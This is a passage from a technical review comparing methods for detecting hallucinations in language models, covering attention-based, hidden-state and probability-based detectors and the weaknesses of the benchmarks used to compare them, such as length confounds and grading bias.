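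The tests for errors of fact used questions based on Wikipedia and prompts about things that do not exist. The tests for errors against a source used passages that do not contain the answer, contradict themselves or contradict real-world knowledge. In the last case, the model should follow the passage even though it is false. The study compared detectors on six instruction-tuned models and tried several versions of RAUQ. One version replaces the weight on the preceding token with the average weight on all input tokens, and another uses the average over all earlier tokens.

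Semantic entropy was best at detecting errors of fact. It did poorly on errors against a source, where the versions of RAUQ that average over the input or over all earlier tokens were best. With Qwen 2.5 7B on self-contradictory passages, the AUROCs were:

| Detector | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.47 |
| Perplexity | 0.50 |
| RAUQ | 0.71 |
| RAUQ, average over the input | 0.72 |
| RAUQ, average over all earlier tokens | 0.72 |

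Semantic entropy probably fails here because the model repeats its errors. If a passage gives two dates for the same event, the model may pick the same one in every sample.

The success of the other versions probably has little to do with which tokens the model attends to. A token's attention weights add up to one, so their average over all earlier tokens is about one divided by the number of those tokens, however the model distributes them. After a passage of 300 tokens, that average is at most 0.0033, and so is the average over the input. Hajji and colleagues report that the two versions gave almost identical results and attribute this to low attention values.

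With weights this small, the attention term in RAUQ's formula practically vanishes, and the confidence of every token after the first is close to αPᵢ. The score then becomes

u ≈ ln(perplexity) − (1 − 1/N) ln α

The second part depends only on the number of tokens, N. With α = 0.2, it adds nothing to a one-token answer, 0.80 to a two-token answer and 1.45 to a ten-token answer. The rise in AUROC from 0.50 for perplexity to 0.72 may therefore come mainly from answer length. That would be plausible if the model gives a short reply such as "unknown" when it detects the contradiction, and a longer one when it answers wrongly. A detector based on length alone would settle the question, but the comparison doesn't include one.

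The original RAUQ still uses the attention weight on the preceding token, so this argument only partly applies to it. Over all the data combined, its AUROC averaged 0.79 across the six models, compared with 0.77 for semantic entropy and 0.75 for perplexity. Some of that lead may come from tuning, because Hajji and colleagues chose α to maximise AUROC on the same benchmarks.

They also found no benefit from selecting a single head. Averaging over all heads gave a higher AUROC than RAUQ's selection for five of the six models, though by less than 0.01 each time. Vazhentsev and colleagues found that averaging hid most of the difference between right and wrong answers. If averaging does not harm the finished detector, the special heads may matter less than the original examples suggest.

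### Whether the drop in attention causes the error

Vazhentsev and colleagues suggest that the drop occurs because a hallucinating model relies more on general expectations about what usually comes next and less on the exact words before it, so its attention shifts away from those words. This is plausible, but they measured the attention weights without changing them, so their experiment cannot show what causes the error.

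It is even unclear whether the drop in attention comes before or after the model chooses the wrong token, because the paper defines the weight in two ways. The first is the weight on the preceding token while the model generates the current one, and the second is the weight from the current token to the preceding one. In a standard transformer these are different numbers. The model chooses "falcon" while it processes the word before it, and "falcon" gets its own attention weights only in the next step. Under the second definition, the drop therefore comes after the wrong choice and cannot have caused it.

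The drop could also depend on the kind of word. "Falcon" is the word that answers the question, while its neighbours mostly follow from grammar. A head that links words into phrases might give less weight to the preceding token wherever new information begins, so a correct "dagger" might have produced the same drop. van Dijk (2026) trained a probe on how far each head's attention departs from an even spread and found the signal concentrated on names, numbers and other factual tokens. A model can get a fact wrong at these tokens, but they also differ from other tokens when the model is right.

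The lower average weights in wrong TruthfulQA answers are evidence against the idea that the kind of word is the only explanation. They do not rule it out, since wrong answers may contain more names and numbers than right ones. A stricter comparison would use right and wrong answers to the same kind of question, with the same wording up to the word that makes the answer right or wrong.

To test whether the drop in attention causes the error, researchers could raise the head's weight on the preceding token just before the model chooses "falcon" and see whether the model then names the gloves and dagger. If the answer stayed the same, the drop would be a symptom of the error or a feature of the sentence. A detector can use a symptom, but a feature of the sentence is less dependable because it could change with the subject or writing style while the model's accuracy stayed the same.

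## Detectors trained on attention maps

LLM-Check's Attention Score, which barely detects errors, adds up the log determinants of many attention heads. In *Hallucination Detection in LLMs Using Spectral Features of Attention Maps*, Binkowski, Janiak and colleagues (2025) kept each head's value separate and trained a classifier on these values. On trivia questions answered by Llama 3.1 8B, AUROC rose from 0.53 to 0.84. Adding up the heads probably cancels much of the signal, because a high value can go with right answers in one head and wrong answers in another. A trained classifier gives each head its own weight, but it needs labelled answers.

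### Attention to the question and to the source

The SAT Probe, which Yuksekgonul and colleagues published in 2023, uses attention weights from before the model starts its answer. It treats a question as a set of constraints. "Which basketball player was born in 1988?" has two, the sport and the year. The probe takes the attention weight from the last token of the prompt to the words that state a constraint, for every head in every layer. A logistic regression then uses these weights to estimate whether the answer will satisfy that constraint. If attention to "1988" is weak, the model is more likely to name someone born in another year. The user has to identify the constraint words first, which is easy for questions built from a template and harder for ordinary ones.

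Lookback Lens, a detector that Chuang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Lookback Lens*, designed for summaries and answers based on a document, compares attention to the source with attention to the model's own new text. For each head and each new token, it computes

lookback ratio = s / (s + n)

where s is the average attention weight on a token of the prompt, including the source, and n is the average weight on a token the model has already written. Suppose a head puts 60% of its attention on a 300-token article and 40% on the 20 tokens of summary written so far. The averages are 0.002 and 0.02, so the ratio is 0.09. If the head still divides its attention 60 to 40 when the summary has reached 100 tokens, the ratio is 0.33. The ratio therefore depends on the position in the answer as well as on the head's use of the source.

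The detector averages each head's ratio over a passage of the model's output and feeds the averages (1,024 for Llama 2 7B) to a logistic regression. Chuang and colleagues trained it on that model's news summaries and its answers to questions about supplied documents, in which GPT-4o had marked the unsupported passages. When the passage boundaries were given in advance, its AUROC was 0.91 for answers and 0.89 for summaries. A classifier trained on the hidden states of layer 28 scored 0.91 and 0.83.

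### Learning how one token depends on another

Focus and RAUQ use fixed formulas to pass uncertainty from one token to the next. Vazhentsev, Fadeeva and colleagues (2025), in *Unconditional Truthfulness*, learn this step from data with a method called TAD (Trainable Attention-based Dependency). They start from a rule of probability. If A means that an early statement is true and B that a later one is, then

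P(B) = P(B | A) × P(A) + P(B | not A) × (1 − P(A))

As in the earlier "Sydney" example, the language model supplies only P(B | A). If P(A) is 0.67, P(B | A) is 0.98 and P(B | not A) is 0.05, then P(B) is 0.67. In a real answer, each token depends on many earlier ones, and nobody knows the missing term. TAD estimates the result from attention weights:

1. The model answers the training questions, and software scores each answer against a reference. Every token in an answer gets that answer's score as its target.
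2. A first regression learns to predict the target from token probabilities alone.
3. A second regression receives the token's own probability and three kinds of information about each of the ten tokens before it: its probability, its score from the first regression, and the attention weight on it in every head of every layer.
4. For a new answer, the second regression works from left to right and reuses its own scores for the earlier tokens. The uncertainty is one minus the average score.

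For a model with 32 layers of 32 heads, the second regression takes 10,240 attention weights per token as input. The first stage is essential. Training in a single stage cut the mean PRR for Llama 3.1 8B from 0.55 to 0.24. All tokens in an answer share one target, so a regression given an earlier token's true score during training can copy it. On a new answer, it has no reliable score to copy.

Vazhentsev and colleagues tested TAD on 11 datasets of summaries, translations, questions and school maths. The trained detectors learned from 400 to 2,000 examples of the same dataset they were tested on. These are the mean PRRs, again with at most half of the answers discarded:

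| Detector | What it reads | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAD | Attention, probabilities | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Lookback Lens | Attention | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| Sheeps | Hidden states | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.49 |
| SATRMD | Hidden states | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.45 |
| MIND | Hidden states | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.44 |
| SAPLMA | Hidden states | 0.31 | 0.40 | 0.27 |
| Sequence probability | Probabilities, no training | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.29 |
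| Semantic entropy | Five samples, no training | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.23 |

Sheeps learns which tokens' hidden states to emphasise, and SATRMD measures how unusual the hidden states are. TAD has the best average for every model, though it leads Lookback Lens by only 0.03 for Gemma.

The paper's results don't clearly show how much of TAD's score comes from attention. TAD's reported PRR is 0.52 without attention weights, 0.54 with attention alone and 0.55 with both. But the scores for the version without attention are identical to those in another table for a version that uses attention to one previous token, on every dataset the two tables share, so one set is probably a copying error.

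### Pre-trained uncertainty heads

Shelmanov, Fadeeva and colleagues (2025), in *A Head to Predict and a Head to Question*, replace the regression with a small transformer of about 10 million parameters, which they call an uncertainty head. It is a separate module, not one of the language model's attention heads, and attaching it leaves the language model unchanged. For each token, it takes as input the attention weights on two to five preceding tokens in every head and layer, the highest token probabilities, and a marker showing which tokens belong to the claim being judged.

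To train the module for one model, Shelmanov and colleagues had the model write biographies in response to 3,300 prompts. GPT-4o split the text into claims and judged each one, at a cost of about $100. The tests covered biographies and seven other subjects, such as cities, films and inventions. The measure was PR-AUC, the area under a curve that plots how many alarms are correct against how many errors the detector finds. Guessing scores the share of false claims instead of 0.5. The results for Mistral 7B Instruct were:

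| Detector | Biographies | Average of seven new subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty head | 0.66 | 0.44 |
| Factoscope | 0.61 | 0.37 |
| SAPLMA | 0.54 | 0.35 |
| Lookback Lens | 0.56 | 0.34 |
| Claim-conditioned probability | 0.50 | 0.28 |
| Guessing | 0.29 | 0.15 |

Factoscope combines hidden states with changes in the most likely tokens from layer to layer. As with the entity probes, the same procedure labelled the training and test data, which may favour the trained detectors.

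Another comparison used the same small transformer and changed only its inputs. On biographies, attention and probabilities together gave a PR-AUC of 0.64, lookback ratios 0.61 and hidden states 0.58. Adding hidden states to attention and probabilities lowered the score to 0.59. The versions with hidden states began to overfit after one to three passes through the training data, while those with attention could train for more than ten passes without overfitting.

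### Eigenvalues and distance from uniform attention

Binkowski and colleagues treat the attention map as a graph in which tokens are points and attention weights are links. Their method, LapEigvals, uses the graph's Laplacian, L = D − A. Here A is the attention map, and D is a diagonal matrix holding the average attention each token receives from itself and all later tokens. Because the map is triangular, the eigenvalues are simply the diagonal entries of L:

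eigenvalue = average attention received − attention to itself

For the earlier map of "capital of Australia", this gives:

| Token | Average received | To itself | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|---|
| "capital" | 0.80 | 1.00 | −0.20 |
| "of" | 0.255 | 0.27 | −0.015 |
| "Australia" | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0 |

A high eigenvalue marks a token that receives more attention from later tokens than from itself. The method sorts the eigenvalues of each head, keeps up to 100 of the largest, compresses all the kept values to 512 numbers and trains a logistic regression on them. Sorting discards the order of the tokens, so the classifier's input doesn't show which words received the attention. With Llama 3.1 8B, AUROC ranged from 0.79 to 0.89 on six sets of questions, compared with 0.75 to 0.84 for a classifier trained on log determinants.

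van Dijk (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Internal Attention Divergence Signals*, measures how far each head's attention is from an even spread. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the uniform distribution. For weights p over T tokens, it is

divergence = Σ p ln(p × T) = ln T − H

where H is the entropy of the weights. The "Australia" row of the map has weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and its divergence is 1.10 − 0.83 = 0.27. Even attention gives 0, and attention to a single token gives 1.10. The detector averages this number over the answer for each head. It then trains a logistic regression with a penalty that sets most heads' weights to zero. The AUROCs were:

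| Questions | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen3 4B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (multiple choice) | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| TriviaQA | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| HotpotQA (several facts to combine) | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 0.77 | 0.95 | 0.79 |

The TriviaQA results for Llama and Mistral are identical to the last digit, including accuracy and calibration, so one of them may be an error.

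The comparisons with other detectors are weak because van Dijk took the competing scores from other papers. On HotpotQA with Mistral, the divergence method scored 0.78, compared with 0.71 for TOHA, another attention-based method, and 0.70 for both semantic entropy and SelfCheckGPT. On TruthfulQA, van Dijk reports a clear lead over LapEigvals, but the model had to choose a letter in one method's test and write an answer in the other's.

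Text length may also contribute, since ln T grows with it. Van Dijk tested answer length alone on TriviaQA, found an AUROC of 0.36 and dismissed it as a weak reverse correlation. Reversing the scores turns 0.36 into 0.64, so longer answers were wrong noticeably more often. A trained classifier can use that pattern, although it is too weak to account for an AUROC of 0.84.

### Combining attention with hidden states

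An attention weight shows how strongly a token draws on another but not what information it takes. Two further methods use hidden states to fill this gap. ReDeEP, which Sun and colleagues published in 2024, checks answers based on retrieved documents and computes two scores for each token:

- The context score uses attention to pick the source tokens that a head draws on most. It then measures how similar their hidden states are to the hidden state of the new token.
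- The knowledge score converts the hidden state into token probabilities before and after a feed-forward update and measures how much they change. A large change suggests that the model is adding something from memory.

ReDeEP combines the scores from selected heads and layers:

hallucination score = weighted knowledge scores − weighted context scores

ReDeEP treats a token as suspicious when the feed-forward layers change the prediction a lot and the result has little in common with the source. In the HotpotQA comparison that van Dijk cites, its AUROC was only 0.49. That result covers one model and one dataset, but it suggests that ReDeEP's two scores do not separate right from wrong answers in every setting.

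The ICR probe, from 2025, uses hidden states and attention maps to test whether attention explains how a hidden state changes. At each layer, it measures how far a token's update points in the direction of each available token's hidden state, turns these measurements into a distribution, and compares it with the attention weights. If the two match, the update mostly carries information that attention brought from other tokens. If they differ, the feed-forward network probably contributed more. The probe averages the mismatch over the answer's tokens to get one number per layer, and a small neural network uses these numbers to detect hallucinations.

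### Where the signal lies

Several of these papers suggest that the middle layers are especially informative. TAD's regression gives them the largest weights, though the first and last layers also matter on most tasks. Shelmanov and colleagues found that attention in single middle layers was a fairly strong detector. Binkowski and colleagues found no consistent best layer, and a classifier using all layers always beat one using the best single layer. In van Dijk's own test, removing the middle third of the layers lowered AUROC from 0.858 to 0.844, and removing the 50 most heavily weighted heads raised it to 0.872. This also suggests that the signal is spread out, with other heads carrying much of the same information.

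The papers differ more on which tokens it is useful to measure attention to. Lookback Lens uses attention to the source document, while Shelmanov and colleagues found that attention to the immediately preceding token was most strongly linked to errors. These findings are compatible because they concern different errors. Lookback Lens is meant to detect statements that a document does not support, and the biographies that Shelmanov and colleagues studied had no source document.

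The evidence that the signal concentrates on names and numbers is weak. Van Dijk found that 73% of the 1% of words with the most extreme divergence in TriviaQA answers were names. But the analysis covered only 1,445 words, so that 1% is about 15 words. Names made up two-thirds of all the words analyzed, and only five of the 1,445 were numbers.

It is also unclear whether concentrated attention indicates a correct or a wrong answer. The most extreme concentrations were more common in wrong answers, although van Dijk expected attention to spread out when a model lacks knowledge. The direction of the relationship varies between heads, so a detector needs training to use this measure. Divergence over the prompt alone, before the model answers, gave an AUROC of 0.77, compared with 0.87 over the answer, which suggests that the detector is partly detecting difficult questions.

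### New subjects and new tasks

Vazhentsev and colleagues also trained the detectors on several sets of questions and tested them on a set left out of training, and then on summaries and translations. The table compares these results with training on the test's own dataset, using mean PRR for Llama 3.1 8B:

| Detector | Questions: same dataset | Questions: new dataset | Summaries and translation: same dataset | Summaries and translation: trained on questions |
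|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAD | 0.56 | 0.43 | 0.53 | 0.11 |
| Lookback Lens | 0.52 | 0.27 | 0.47 | 0.09 |
| Sheeps | 0.58 | 0.31 | 0.47 | 0.04 |
| SATRMD | 0.54 | 0.32 | 0.43 | 0.32 |
| MIND | 0.52 | 0.18 | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| SAPLMA | 0.32 | −0.02 | 0.32 | −0.02 |
| Sequence probability | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

On a new set of questions, only TAD still beat sequence probability, which needs no training, and it did so by just 0.015. On new tasks, every trained detector except SATRMD scored far below sequence probability. SATRMD's result may be partly due to luck, because on one set of news summaries it did better after training on questions than after training on those summaries.

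The main argument for label-free detectors such as RAUQ is that a trained detector can do worse than chance on a new task without any visible sign. On the same news summaries, TAD's PRR fell to −0.10, which is worse than discarding summaries at random. A user could discover this only by labelling answers from the new task, which is the work a ready-made detector is meant to save.

Measurements only partly support the view that the problem lies more in hidden states than in training. *Truth from uncertainty* (2025), an article from Shelmanov's university, MBZUAI, reports Shelmanov's view that detectors based on hidden states tend to memorise which topics a model handles well. Chuang and colleagues trained detectors on either questions or summaries and tested them on the other. With passage boundaries given, Lookback Lens and the layer-28 hidden-state classifier both averaged an AUROC of about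 0.84. With fixed windows of eight tokens, Lookback Lens scored 0.66 and the hidden-state classifier 0.58. In the table above, however, Lookback Lens lost about as much as Sheeps, and it did slightly worse than SAPLMA on the seven new subjects that Shelmanov and colleagues tested.

Lookback Lens did transfer well in another test. Chuang and colleagues trained it on summaries from one news dataset, then used it to choose among eight candidate continuations while the model summarised articles from another dataset. The share of correct summaries rose from 49% to 59%. Classifiers based on hidden states, used the same way, brought no improvement.

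Another approach is to train one detector broadly and share it. Shelmanov and colleagues released uncertainty heads for several popular models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, so users of those models need no labels of their own. A Gemma 2 9B version trained only on English biographies also worked on biographies in Russian, Chinese and German. In these languages, its gains were 9 to 13 percentage points over label-free methods, which MBZUAI describes as "other systems", and 0 to 6 points over Lookback Lens.

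Broader training data has so far helped little. Training on the other subjects as well as biographies raised PR-AUC on an unseen subject by at most 0.02. Every prompt was a request for facts about a well-known person, place, work or event, so the task never varied. Training on summaries, translations and questions together might still prevent the losses that Vazhentsev and colleagues measured, but this experiment did not test that.

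### New models

A detector trained on one model may need to be adapted when a new model is released. Chuang and colleagues applied a Lookback Lens trained on Llama 2 7B to the 13B version, which has 1,600 attention heads instead of 1,024. They ran the same examples through both models and fitted a linear regression to predict the smaller model's ratios from the larger one's. On question answering, the adapted detector had an AUROC of 0.81, compared with 0.93 for a detector trained on the larger model.

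Matching heads across models by position does not work, even when the models have the same number of layers and heads. *LEMON* (Bar-Shalom, Geva and colleagues, 2026) compared lookback ratios in Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, which both have 32 layers of 32 heads. For the same hallucinated token, the values at matching positions had a correlation of 0.04. The order of heads within a layer is arbitrary, because swapping two heads and their matrices leaves the model's output unchanged. Van Dijk found no head that the detector selected in all three models, but the models could still share a signal, since heads with the same function can have different positions.

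LEMON is a graph neural network, which passes information between linked points. Each point is a token, and the links carry the attention weights of every head and layer. LEMON treats the heads within a layer as an unordered set and also takes token probabilities as input. Bar-Shalom and colleagues trained it on labelled answers from several models and applied it to another model without new labels. Across 16 models and six datasets of hallucinations and jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into harmful output), it beat the strongest competing method by up to 14 AUROC points. It adds less than 8% overhead to generating an answer and can stop the model partway through.

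## Whether more access gives better detection

Most results so far come from papers that introduce a detector and compare it with older ones on models and questions the authors chose. Measuring how much access improves detection requires every detector to score the same answers. The broadest comparison of this kind is OpenHalDet, a benchmark Li and colleagues published in June 2026.

### Sixteen detectors on the same answers

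OpenHalDet covers 17 datasets: eight sets of questions, plus maths, science, code, summaries, tool calls, answers based on retrieved documents and a multilingual reading test. Four instruction-tuned models wrote the answers. Every detector worked from the same answers, the same five extra samples per question and the same labels from GPT-4o-mini. These are the AUROCs, averaged over all datasets and over the detectors at each level of access:

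| Model | Black-box | Gray-box | White-box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.676 | 0.678 | 0.690 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.661 | 0.665 | 0.659 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.606 | 0.646 | 0.650 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.618 | 0.652 | 0.658 |

By this measure, access hardly matters for the Llama models. For the Qwen models, token probabilities add 0.03 to 0.04, and internal signals add almost nothing more. But a user needs only one good detector, and the average for a group depends on how many weak ones it contains. The best detectors at each level differ more:

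| Model | Best black-box | Best gray-box | Best white-box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | SelfCheckGPT, 0.72 | Perplexity, 0.73 | SAPLMA, 0.78 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | SelfCheckGPT, 0.69 | Length-normalised entropy, 0.68 | MIND, 0.75 |
| Qwen3 8B | SelfCheckGPT, 0.62 | Self-evaluation, 0.72 | SAPLMA, 0.76 |
| Qwen3 14B | Word overlap between samples, 0.63 | Self-evaluation, 0.71 | MIND, 0.76 |

Length-normalised entropy averages the negative log probabilities of several sampled answers. Self-evaluation works like P(True). On question answering alone, with Llama 3.1 8B, PRISM scored 0.820 and SAPLMA 0.810, compared with 0.760 for perplexity and 0.737 for the entailment version of SelfCheckGPT.

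Li and colleagues conclude that more access raises the best performance detectors can reach but does not guarantee better detection. Most of their results support the first part of that conclusion. A white-box detector had the highest AUROC in 25 of the 32 combinations of four models and eight kinds of task. Part of that lead may be luck, since they tested eight white-box methods but only three black-box and five gray-box ones. A smaller test with Llama 3.3 70B gave a similar result, with the white-box method MIND averaging 0.80 over seven datasets and self-evaluation, the best gray-box method, averaging 0.74.

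### Labels or access

In 24 of those 25 combinations, a detector trained on labelled answers performed best. Li and colleagues used 60% of each dataset for training and 20% for testing. According to the implementation notes in their appendix, SAPLMA, MIND, PRISM, the ICR probe and the semantic entropy probe learned from right-or-wrong labels in the training portion. The original versions of MIND and the semantic entropy probe did not need such labels, and a summary table in the appendix still lists MIND as unsupervised.

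CCS and HaloScope also use the labels, though only to set the direction of their scores or to tune their settings. EigenScore is the one white-box detector that uses none. No black-box or gray-box detector in the benchmark has any training at all, so the comparison between levels of access is also a comparison between detectors with and without labels. Splitting the white-box group makes this visible:

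| Model | Gray-box | White-box, trained on right-or-wrong labels | Other white-box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.678 | 0.743 | 0.603 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.665 | 0.688 | 0.610 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.646 | 0.680 | 0.599 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.652 | 0.693 | 0.599 |

The three remaining white-box detectors have a lower average score than both the gray-box and black-box groups. EigenScore scored below perplexity with every model, by between 0.01 and 0.11. It also scored below word overlap between samples with every model, although the two were practically level for Qwen3 8B. The comparison with word overlap is the most direct in the benchmark, because both methods measure how much the same five samples differ, EigenScore using hidden states and word overlap using only the words.

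The best results for Llama 3.1 8B show which experiments are missing:

| What the detector reads | Without labelled answers | Trained on labelled answers |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.72 (SelfCheckGPT) | not tested |
| Token probabilities | 0.73 (perplexity) | not tested |
| Hidden states | 0.62 (EigenScore) | 0.78 (SAPLMA) |

Someone who has labelled answers would want to compare the three cells in the last column, but two of them are empty. HALT and LARS, which learn from token probabilities, could fill one, and an ordinary text classifier could fill the other. Until someone runs them on these answers, we can't tell how much of the 0.05 lead over perplexity comes from labels and how much from access. Labels alone can have a large effect, as they did when Binkowski and colleagues trained a classifier on the values that the Attention Score adds up.

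Labels are not enough if the detector's input contains too little information. The ICR probe had the same labels as SAPLMA but reached only 0.59 to 0.61, perhaps because it reduces the model's internal signals to one number per layer. A full hidden state evidently contains more that a classifier can use. How much it helps depends on the questions, as these results for Llama 3.1 8B show:

| Questions | SelfCheckGPT (entailment) | Perplexity | EigenScore | SAPLMA |
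|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.73 | 0.92 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.77 |

SAPLMA does no better on trivia than methods that need neither labels nor hidden states, but it does much better than they do on TruthfulQA, where models tend to repeat common misconceptions. Hidden states may reveal some confident errors that can't be detected from the output, or the probe may have learned which kinds of question the model tends to get wrong. Training and testing on the same dataset can't distinguish between these explanations, and the large drops in performance on unfamiliar data described earlier make the second hard to dismiss.

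The benchmark's efficiency measurements also give some indication of how SAPLMA performs with few labels. For these, Li and colleagues used at most 100 examples from each of four datasets, with about 60 for training and 20 for testing. SAPLMA's average AUROC with Llama 3.2 3B was 0.58, compared with 0.72 on the same datasets in the main experiment. The average for perplexity, which needs no training, was higher than in the main experiment, at 0.77 rather than 0.67. Much of this is noise because the test sets were so small, but a user with a few dozen labelled answers cannot count on SAPLMA matching its results in the main experiment.

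### Reasons for caution about the weaker detectors

Label-free white-box detection may have scored low partly because of how Li and colleagues adapted the methods. For EigenScore, OpenHalDet uses five samples instead of ten and averages the hidden states over the saved tokens, although Chen and colleagues had found that averaging works less well than reading the last token. HaloScope's scores are identical for the two Llama models on nine of the 17 datasets, so some of them are probably copying errors.

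A 2025 comparison by Vazhentsev and colleagues also counts against EigenScore, which had a lower PRR than sequence probability on question answering and translation with all four of their models.

The gray-box group has a similar problem. For Qwen3 8B, length-normalised entropy and perplexity have exactly the same AUROC on 13 datasets. When the samples' logprobs are missing, the benchmark's code computes length-normalised entropy from the single answer's logprobs, which ranks answers exactly as perplexity does. The two rows for this model are therefore mostly duplicates.

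The benchmark also overstates the performance of weak detectors. Li and colleagues use the test answers to choose whether high or low scores from each detector indicate a hallucination, which a user would have to know in advance. A detector that ranks answers backwards, with an AUROC of 0.40, therefore gets 0.60, and none of the published values is below 0.50. On the coding dataset HumanEval, whose test set for Llama 3.2 3B has 33 answers, guessing would average at least 0.58 under this rule.

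### Attention and a second comparison

OpenHalDet provides little evidence about attention maps. The ICR probe is the only detector in it that uses them, and it combines them with hidden states. OpenHalDet omits Lookback Lens, TAD, LapEigvals and all the label-free attention methods, including RAUQ, which had the highest average PRR in its developers' own tests.

A smaller comparison does include one of these methods. Su, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unification of Hallucination Detection and Fact Verification for Large Language Models*, tested detectors on six sets of 500 factual questions. Their framework, UniFact, has a language model label each answer using the reference answer and supporting passages. Human annotators agreed with more than 97% of the labels they checked. These are the AUROCs, averaged over the six sets:

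| Detector | Signals used | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length-normalised entropy | Token probabilities | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| Focus | Token probabilities and attention | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| MIND | Hidden states | 0.69 | 0.60 |
| SelfCheckGPT (entailment) | Text of samples | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| SAPLMA | Hidden states | 0.58 | 0.55 |

This ranking is nearly the reverse of OpenHalDet's. The entropy score beat both probes on five of the six sets with each model, and attention gave Focus no advantage. Some of the researchers had helped to develop MIND, so they had no obvious reason to put it at a disadvantage. They do not state what data they trained SAPLMA on. If neither probe was trained on answers to these questions, the results fit the earlier finding that probes lose much of their accuracy on unfamiliar data.

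UniFact also includes a classifier that nearly fills the empty text cell in the earlier grid. This small BERT model, trained on labelled answers, reads only the question, the answer and passages retrieved from Wikipedia. It beat MIND on five of the six sets with each model. The retrieved passages give it facts that MIND lacks, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of labels. It does show that a text-only detector can outperform a probe when it has labels and evidence to check the answer against. Averaging a retrieval-based score with the entropy score often worked better than either alone, because retrieval can catch confident errors, and uncertainty still provides a signal when the search finds nothing relevant.

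### LM-Polygraph

The answer depends on how access is defined, as an older benchmark shows. In *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph*, Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues (2024) implemented 29 methods and compared methods on 11 tasks, including translation, summaries and fact-checking in four languages. They call 19 of the methods white-box, but 15 of these need only token probabilities. The other four read hidden states and measure how far a new input lies from the model's training data. The benchmark has no probes trained to recognise errors and no detectors based on attention maps. Comparing its white-box and black-box methods therefore mainly shows the value of token probabilities.

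Vashurin and colleagues observe that simple scores from one answer's token probabilities often perform as well as methods that need much more computation. They also address the problem that a raw uncertainty score means little to a user, which AUROC does not capture. One of their solutions sorts a set of marked answers into bins by uncertainty score. A new answer's confidence is then the average quality of the answers in its bin. If answers scoring between 0.4 and 0.6 were right 70% of the time, a new answer scoring 0.5 gets a confidence of 0.7. Even a label-free detector therefore needs some marked answers before its scores can be read as probabilities, though far fewer than a probe with thousands of weights would need.

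### What access saves in computing time

Access makes a much clearer difference to cost than to accuracy. Li and colleagues measured how long each detector took on up to 100 answers from Llama 3.2 3B, using one GPU and averaging over four datasets:

| Detector | Extra text generated per answer | Seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | None | 4.5 |
| SAPLMA | None | 4.6 |
| Stated confidence | One short reply | 10.9 |
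| MIND | None | 84.3 |
| Self-evaluation | One longer reply | 173.9 |
| EigenScore | Five samples | 433.7 |
| SelfCheckGPT (entailment) | Five samples | 441.1 |
| Semantic entropy | Five samples | 443.8 |

Comparing samples took almost 100 times as long as computing perplexity, and nearly all of that time went into generating the samples. The published results list SAR at only 5.1 seconds, although it needs the same five samples, so that figure must exclude the time to generate them.

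For Llama 3.1 8B, perplexity was slightly more accurate than any black-box detector and took about 1% of the time sampling did. For Llama 3.2 3B, SelfCheckGPT was more accurate than perplexity by 0.03. A customer without token probabilities may therefore lose little accuracy but has to pay for several answers to every question. SAPLMA appears as fast as perplexity in the table, but its time excludes labelling its training answers.

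### Answer length and the marking of answers

OpenHalDet and UniFact both rely on a language model to decide which answers are right. Many earlier papers used ROUGE-L instead, which measures word overlap with a reference answer. It finds the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order and calculates

F1 = 2 × shared words / (words in answer + words in reference)

When answers are graded by word overlap with a reference answer, an answer usually counts as correct if it scores above 0.3. If the reference is "Canberra", the answer "Canberra" scores 1. "The capital of Australia is Canberra" shares one word with the reference, so it scores 2 × 1 / (6 + 1) = 0.29 and counts as a hallucination. A detector that merely gives long answers higher uncertainty scores would then appear to detect errors.

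Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues measured the effect in *The Illusion of Progress* (2025). They scored the same detectors once with ROUGE-L and once with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, on three sets of questions. The average AUROCs were:

| Detector | Llama 3.1 8B: ROUGE-L | Llama 3.1 8B: judge | Mistral 7B: ROUGE-L | Mistral 7B: judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EigenScore | 0.763 | 0.686 | 0.817 | 0.656 |
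| Semantic entropy | 0.751 | 0.760 | 0.782 | 0.712 |
| Perplexity | 0.715 | 0.725 | 0.737 | 0.570 |

When answers were marked with ROUGE-L, EigenScore beat semantic entropy and perplexity for both models, so access to hidden states seemed to help. When the judge marked them, semantic entropy beat EigenScore for both models, and perplexity beat it for Llama. Two other label-free scores computed from hidden states did even worse than EigenScore. Measures based only on answer length rivalled semantic entropy. Including five example answers in the prompt made the answer format more uniform, and the gap between the two marking methods mostly narrowed.

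The judge also agreed with human labels much better than ROUGE-L did, with an F1 of 0.83 compared with 0.57 on 200 answers. The sample was chosen to include many answers on which the judge and ROUGE-L disagreed, so ROUGE-L is probably more reliable on ordinary answers than these scores suggest.

A better judge reduces the problem but does not necessarily remove it. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (2025) shows that any bias shared by a detector and the marking method shifts AUROC systematically, so collecting more answers does not correct it. Answer length is the clearest example of such a bias, but a judge might also favour a writing style that tends to accompany high stated confidence.

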